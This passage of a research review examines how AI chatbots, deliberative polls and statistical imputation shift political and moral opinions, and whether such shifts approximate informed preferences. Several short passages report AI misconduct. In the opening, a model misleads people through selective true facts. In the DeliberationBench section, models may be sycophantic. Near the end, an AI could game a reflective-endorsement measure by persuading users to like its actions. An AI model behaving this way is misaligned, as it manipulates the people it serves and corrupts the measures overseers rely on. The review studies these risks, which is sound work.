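Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate removed most of its power to mislead. In 15 per cent of those conversations, it did not make the case for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, belief still rose, and true claims were often enough to raise it. Among the quarter of conversations with the highest accuracy, belief rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three experiments. A model can mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. To establish that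 a person has moved towards her informed preference, someone must therefore check what the model left out as well as each claim it made.

Two results suggest that the truth still has some advantage. In the first experiment, arguments against a theory moved 16 per cent of people by at least 40 points, while arguments for it moved only 7 per cent that far. Also, when people later saw corrections of a model's false claims, those who had heard the case for a theory believed it less than they had at the start, whereas in the last experiment the effect of arguments against a theory survived the corrections. Measuring belief after corrections is a better test of informed opinion than measuring the first change, because it shows which changes last when people learn more. This test may not work as well for policy questions, where both sides can have good arguments and accurate facts.

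The source can also matter. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting misconceptions about economics when people thought it was politically biased. People who ignore accurate information for this reason may keep opinions they would drop if they heard the same facts from someone they trusted.

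### Using deliberative polls as a standard

Most people who ask a chatbot about politics don't ask it to persuade them. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) studied how models affect opinions in that situation and compared the effects with those of deliberative polls. They took 65 proposals from four American polls: the 2019 event in Dallas and the later ones on climate, voting rules and chatbots.

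The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six models: Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Scout. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. The only instruction to the models in the policy discussions was not to reveal their name or maker. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

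Across proposals, the average change after the conversations correlated with the average change in the original poll, both for the questions about American politics (p = 0.02) and for those about chatbots (p = 0.01). There was no such correlation among people who had talked about travel. The six models had similar effects on opinion, even though participants rated some as much more accurate and enjoyable than others.

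This kind of correlation can be high even when the changes differ in size and direction. Suppose a poll changed average support for three proposals by −1, 0 and +1 points, and conversations with a model changed it by +0.1, +0.3 and +0.5. The correlation would be perfect, although the model raised support for the first proposal, which the poll lowered, and raised support for the third by only half as much as the poll did. The result shows that proposals that gain more support in deliberative polls also tend to gain more in conversations with models, but not that a ten-minute conversation can replace a weekend of deliberation.

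The standard is also noisy. Of the 65 proposals, 36 come from the 2023 poll on chatbots, where only four changed significantly more among American participants than in the comparison group. Random error in the poll results would be more likely to hide a real link than to create a false one, so the true correlation may be stronger than the study found.

A more basic assumption is that deliberative polls change opinions in a good way. Hewitt and colleagues defend this by arguing that people with different politics can accept the procedure without agreeing on which way opinions should move. They concede that someone has to choose the briefing material, that the polls reflect Western liberal ideas about democracy, and that results go out of date, which is why they left out questions on immigration. A model might also supply an important fact that the briefing omitted, and would then look worse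 for informing people better. They therefore advise against training models to match the polls.

Language models and deliberative polls could also agree because they share a slant. Sanders suspected that organisers' liberal outlook influences deliberative polls. If the text used to train language models leans the same way, models and polls would move people in similar directions even if neither brought them closer to an informed preference. Repeating the comparison with briefings by organisers of different political outlooks would help test this.

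### Information without other people

The average gap between Democrats and Republicans on these proposals shrank by 0.31 points in the original polls, but was effectively unchanged after the conversations with AI (0.03 points wider). The spread of opinion among all participants grew slightly, though not significantly more than among those who had talked about travel.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, a tendency known as sycophancy. Another possible explanation is that participants met nobody from the other side. Results from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that Google DeepMind researchers designed to find common ground, fit this second explanation. Members of a small group write down their opinions, the system drafts a statement that all of them might accept, and it revises the draft after they criticise it. Tessler, Evans and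 colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that this process left groups less divided. Unlike the models in DeliberationBench, the system worked from the views of the other people in the group.

An experiment by Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, combined a private conversation with a group discussion. The 1,173 American participants read a neutral introduction to one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people on Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) to work, or letting the police use live facial recognition. They then prepared for seven minutes in one of three ways and held a text discussion in groups of three.

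One group of participants talked to Google's open model gemma-4-31b-it, which had instructions to stay neutral and ask questions. It asked them what they knew, what they were only assuming and how an opponent might reason. If they asked for facts, it suggested looking them up. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

| Preparation | Changed their answer while preparing | Average change by the end, on a 7-point scale | Narrowing of the group's range of opinion during discussion |
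|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with the model | 30% | 0.73 points | 0.56 points |
| Writing alone | 23% | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Unrelated video | 17% | 0.79 | 0.37 |

People who talked to the model changed their minds earlier, but by the end had moved no further than the other participants. In all three conditions, average opinion moved about a third of a point against facial recognition and the work requirement, and hardly moved on broadcasting. The differences in how much groups converged are small enough to be due to chance.

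The model's clearest effect was on discussion quality. On an index that rewards giving reasons and respecting counterarguments, about 62 per cent of the groups that had prepared with the model scored above the typical group that had watched the video. The benefit was concentrated in groups whose members disagreed at the start. The same model guided the reflection and scored the discussions, so its scores may have favoured the style of argument it had encouraged. Li and colleagues found its scores consistent with those of another Google model and with human judgements of 108 messages.

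## Can the measured changes be extended to full information?

A deliberative poll usually lasts a weekend, and Althaus's 1992 quiz had 18 questions. Results like these describe people who know somewhat more than the public but not everything relevant. Any claim about a fully informed public has to extrapolate from these results, so it matters first whether they are accurate for the smaller differences in knowledge they cover.

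Sturgis (2003) tested this directly in *Knowledge and collective preferences* by applying imputation and deliberative polling to the same British respondents. The two methods gave broadly similar estimates across a range of prominent policy areas. Both showed that knowledge strongly affected individuals' opinions. On most issues these effects largely cancelled out, so collective opinion shifted only modestly, but on a significant minority of issues it shifted substantially.

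This helps assess the two arguments that ignorance does little harm, both of which Luskin and colleagues reject. Strong individual effects count against the claim that people already hold the opinions they would hold if well informed. The weaker claim, that their errors cancel out, is nearly true for most of Sturgis's issues but fails for the rest. As in Althaus's results, knowledge moved people in different directions, so a modest collective shift can hide much larger changes in individual preferences.

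How much the agreement between the methods proves depends on what kind of error they make. Let $t$ be the true information effect on an issue, $s$ an error that both methods share, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ the errors peculiar to each. The two estimates are

$$M_1=t+s+u_1,\qquad M_2=t+s+u_2$$

and the difference between them is $u_1-u_2$. The shared error drops out, so close agreement says nothing about its size.

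Agreement between the two methods is still reassuring about errors that would affect only one of them, and the main worries about each method are mostly of that kind. Upbringing can distort an imputed opinion, but it can't explain why someone changes her mind over a weekend. She might do that to please the organisers, but that wouldn't explain why informed and uninformed people differ in an ordinary survey. Both methods could share an error that comes from the survey questions or the kind of people who take part. They could also share one that comes from the standard of knowledge, if the people who write briefings and sit on expert panels think much like the people who do well on political quizzes.

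The methods also sometimes give conflicting results. On prison spending, deliberation in Manchester moved people in the opposite direction from the one associated with general knowledge in Gilens's American data.

### Beyond the top score

By Althaus's standard, a weekend is too short to make anyone informed. If a weekend and a top quiz score nevertheless lead to similar opinions, years of extra learning may not change opinions much further, which would make extrapolation safer. But a broad similarity between two estimates is weak support for extrapolating. Top scorers also fall far short of full knowledge, some of which nobody has. For a carbon tax, full knowledge would include its effects on emissions, prices and jobs, how other countries would respond and what the government would do with the money.

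The equation used for imputation gives no guidance beyond the highest score in the data. Suppose 60 per cent of people with 9 right answers out of 18 favour a policy, and 50 per cent of those with all 18. In log-odds, support falls by about 0.41 for every nine answers. If that trend continued, support would be 31 per cent among people who knew twice as much as a top scorer and 4 per cent among people who knew five times as much. If opinion levelled off at the top score, it would stay at 50 per cent. The survey fits both predictions equally well. (It is also unclear what "five times as much" would mean, since a quiz score ranks people and doesn't count everything they know.)

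There is some evidence that opinion levels off as people receive more information. In the second of Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy theories, one tailored message had most of the effect of a whole conversation. Opinions on familiar subjects, such as the euro in Denmark and the airport in New Haven, also moved less than opinions on unfamiliar ones. But knowledge can also increase the effect of a new fact, since Gilens's facts had the greatest effect on people who already knew the most about politics. Opinion may level off only because people keep hearing the same things. In Kuziemko and colleagues' experiment, opinion moved most on the estate tax, about which few people knew the facts.

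The amount of new information may be the wrong thing to extrapolate from. Goyal and colleagues studied a 2021 deliberation with 617 participants from 38 American colleges and universities, using a language model to rate 6,232 statements from the discussions for support, justification and novelty. Groups tended to move towards the positions their members had voiced, and the link was stronger where members gave better reasons, but not where they introduced more new points. The study had no control group and can't establish cause, but it suggests that two people with the same facts could reach different views because one had heard the facts explained better.

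### When true facts point in opposite directions

Even if each fact had a fixed effect, the result could depend on when people stopped learning. For example, a town might plan to close its high street to cars, with 45 per cent of residents in favour at first.

| What residents know | Support |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond what they knew before | 45% |
| Shops in similar towns sold more after a closure | 57% |
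| Also, the closure would add ten minutes to most bus journeys | 42% |
| Also, a bus lane due next year would remove the delay | 54% |

All three facts are true. A researcher who stopped after the first would report an information effect of +12 points, one who stopped after the second would report −3, and one who stopped after the third would report +9. Each would be right about what people thought at that stage, but the majority changes sides after each fact.

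The third fact also shows why the results of single-fact experiments can't simply be added together. It raises support by 12 points among residents who know about the delay. Residents who don't know about the delay have no reason to care that a bus lane would remove it, so an experiment that told them only about the bus lane would find no effect. A real example comes from Sato's Japanese study, where one man became more certain of his support for the death penalty when he learned about parole, but would have accepted abolition if prisoners could serve life without parole.

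The effects of many remaining facts would only partly cancel out. If 100 further facts each moved support 1 point up or down, independently and at random, support would on average end up about 8 points from where it began. That is slightly more than the average shift Althaus found between actual and informed opinion. To expect a smaller change, we would need a reason to think that the missing facts are few, weak or already reflected in people's opinions.

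### Order and choice

A person who weighs every fact on its merits will reach the same view whatever order she hears them in. But people often find evidence less convincing when it goes against their current view, as the students in Lord and colleagues' study did. Suppose someone starts undecided, at 0, and each fact moves her by 1 point, or by half a point if it goes against her current leaning. If she hears two facts in favour of a policy and then two against, she goes to 1, 2, 1.5 and finally 1. If she hears the two against it first, she ends at −1. She hears the same four facts both times and always moves in the direction each fact supports, but she ends up on opposite sides.

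Experience with moral questions doesn't seem to protect people from order effects. In a 2012 experiment by Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman, professional philosophers judged pairs of moral dilemmas. The order of the cases affected philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's, and also changed which general principles they endorsed afterwards. In a second study, in 2015, the effects were no smaller when philosophers had to pause and consider other versions of the case, or when they said they were experts on the problem. These experiments varied the order of cases, not facts, and none lasted long enough to show whether the effects would wear off.

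The deliberative poll in New Haven gives a more hopeful result. On a scale from −1 to 1, groups that discussed revenue-sharing first moved towards it by 0.40 in total, and groups that discussed it second moved by 0.31. With 133 participants, chance could easily explain a gap of that size. But the researchers varied the order of two separate topics, which is less likely to matter than the order of arguments about one topic.

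Unless people receive all the information, it matters which information they receive. A language model can move people towards or away from the same belief, depending on which side it argues, and sometimes its claims are mostly accurate. Full information would remove this problem in principle, because nobody would choose what to leave out. In practice somebody always does, and even a person given a thousand relevant facts has to decide which ones to think about.

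### A person is not an average

Suppose a model estimates that half of the people with a given set of characteristics would favour a policy if they were fully informed. This could mean that half would be firmly in favour and half firmly against, or that all of them would waver and say yes about half the times they were asked. The average would be the same, but in the second case none of them would have a settled informed opinion.

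People waver even on serious questions and without new information. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to choose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. They analysed answers from 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the choices came up twice in every session, with the patients' details in a different order each time. On average, participants departed from their own most common answer to a repeated choice 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and they did so more when each patient had several points in their favour. If someone departs from their most common answer at random 20 per cent of the time, any two of their answers to that choice will differ 32 per cent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

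Some of this was probably noise from tiredness or inattention. But some participants seemed to change how they decided, for instance by considering fewer of the patients' characteristics as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been getting bored. Keswani and colleagues point out that an AI system built to follow people's moral preferences should respond to changes that come from working out what matters and ignore those that come from boredom, but that a record of choices doesn't show the cause. They ask whether such a system should follow the earlier preference, the later one or neither.

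A before-and-after survey has the same difficulty. To find out whether a person has a stable informed view, researchers would have to question her several times before giving her the information and several times afterwards. Hardly any of the studies of information effects did this.

### What the best informed think

Experts' views give some indication of what people might think if they had more information. Economists who study trade know far more about it than a top scorer on a civics quiz, though not everything. In 2012 the University of Chicago asked a panel of about 40 leading American economists whether they agreed that freer trade makes production more efficient and gives consumers better choices, and that in the long run these gains are much larger than any effects on employment. About 85 per cent agreed and none disagreed.

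The public is much less sure. Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales asked a representative sample of Americans some of the panel's questions and published the comparison in 2013. The share who agreed with a statement differed between the public and the economists by 35 percentage points on average, and the gap was largest where the economists agreed most among themselves. Differences in income, politics and other characteristics explained only part of the gap. Telling people what the economists thought hardly changed their answers.

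One reading is that the public would agree with economists if it knew what they know, but that hearing their conclusions without the reasons isn't enough. Caplan's imputation for economic beliefs supports this. Sapienza and Zingales suggest another explanation, that ordinary people doubt assumptions economists take for granted, such as that a government will give back the money it raises from a new tax. Someone with that doubt may understand the economics and still reject the policy.

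Even strong agreement among experts can have causes other than knowledge. People who already like markets may be more likely to study economics, and the training may teach a way of judging policies as well as facts about them. Yoram Bauman and Elaina Rose separated selection from training in a 2011 study of students' donations to two social programmes at the University of Washington. Economics majors gave less often than other students, but their economics courses didn't make them less generous, so the difference reflected who had chosen the subject. Among students with other majors, taking economics courses did reduce giving. The study is about generosity, not trade, but it shows that selection and training can both operate in the same class.

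Experts also lack full information. From about 2013, research found that American job losses from Chinese imports were more concentrated and lasted longer than most economists had expected. Most economists still favoured freer trade, but an estimate of informed opinion made in the 1990s would not have reflected these findings.

Philosophers are useful for a different reason, because many of the questions they study depend more on values and arguments than on statistics. For the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers collected the views of 1,785 academic philosophers. When asked what makes actions right, 32 per cent accepted or leaned towards theories based on duties, 31 per cent on consequences and 37 per cent on good character. Respondents could choose more than one. On food, 48 per cent favoured eating both animals and plants, 27 per cent vegetarianism and 18 per cent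 veganism.

Academic philosophers agreed more on some practical questions. About 75 per cent thought the death penalty impermissible and 18 per cent permissible, at a time when a little over half of Americans supported it. This seems to confirm Justice Marshall's prediction about informed citizens, but academic philosophers are also more left-wing than the public, and may have been so before they read any philosophy. The risk of selection is clear in the 2009 survey, where about 72 per cent of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with about 15 per cent of all the philosophers in the main sample. The specialists know the arguments best, but many of them probably chose the subject because they already believed in God.

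Disagreement among experts is easier to interpret than agreement, because their shared background tends to make their views more alike. If philosophers who have read the same books and argued for decades still divide three ways over the basis of ethics, more of the same reading probably wouldn't unite everyone else. But the philosophers may disagree because of facts they don't know. Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, defines a fundamental moral disagreement as one that would persist among rational people who were willing to adjust their views to new evidence and knew all the relevant non-moral facts. No survey can find people who know all those facts, so the philosophers' division is evidence of fundamental disagreement but doesn't prove it.

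### From informed to idealized preferences

Some writers still treat an estimate of informed opinion as a guide to what people really want. Ahlstrom-Vij does so for elections. He accepts that more informed people divide more sharply along party lines, but he doesn't want a model to remove that division, because he thinks it ultimately comes from basic values such as beliefs about who deserves what. A simulation of a voter that left out her values would, in his view, no longer represent her. He would not extend the method to choices such as whom to marry, because a vote affects everybody, while a person's choices about her own life deserve more protection from interference. Caplan's warning about individual tastes is another reason not to extend it to such choices.

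Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI, argues against expecting people to agree even after a great deal of reflection. People with very different outlooks agree today on the value of health, wealth and freedom, which are useful for almost any goal. The essay argues that this agreement will probably break down once people have plenty of all three and must choose between final goals. It also argues that people have done very little moral reflection so far, so their current agreement is weak evidence that they would agree after much more, just as two people who each walk 10 metres from the same spot will still be close together but may be far apart after 100 miles.

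The strength of the comparison depends on how people walk. If they walk in straight lines one degree apart, they are 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres and about 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles. If each person keeps changing direction at random, the distance between them grows much more slowly. If something pulls them towards the same place, they may start far apart and finish together. Facts draw people together in this way when they disagree about what a policy will do. Forethought concedes that much apparent moral disagreement may come from factual mistakes and clear errors of reasoning, which advanced AI could help people correct.

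It argues that many choices would remain that no fact settles. People have to decide how to weigh different goods, how far to trust an intuition against a simple principle, and how much change in themselves they would accept. People who start with different views and choose different AI advisers could therefore reach very different conclusions without anyone making a mistake. They might also ignore those conclusions. Someone who suspects that years of ethical reflection would lead her to stop spending money on her partner's birthday may buy the present anyway. None of the experiments on real people measured changes nearly as large as those this argument concerns, so they can neither confirm nor refute it.

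Much research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions and values, has avoided the problem by taking people's preferences as they are. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reviews papers in the field and finds that 82 per cent use preferences as a stand-in for values and 53 per cent treat values as static.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes to take change into account with a measure called reflective endorsement. Let $\tau$ be the course of events that a person and an AI system go through together, and $\theta_T$ the person's preferences at a later time $T$. The score is

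$$J_{\text{refl}}(\tau)=D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T)$$

where $D_{\text{refl}}$ is how far she still supports what happened when she judges it by those later preferences. This handles regret well, since a choice that pleased her at the time scores badly if she later wishes she had made another. But the score depends on $T$, as the paper acknowledges. A resident of the imaginary town would endorse the closure after the first fact, regret it after the second and endorse it again after the third. On this measure alone, an AI system could also raise its score by persuading her to like whatever it had done.

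*Justice After Identity* (2026) is more cautious, treating human preferences as evidence about what an AI system should do but not as the final standard. The paper suggests that language models could help people look for a reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's term for the state someone reaches by adjusting her principles and her judgements about cases until they fit together. It also warns of "alignment-induced consensus". If millions of people reflected with the help of a few similar models and came to agree, they might agree because of what the models had in common, much as imputation and deliberative polling could agree because they share an error.
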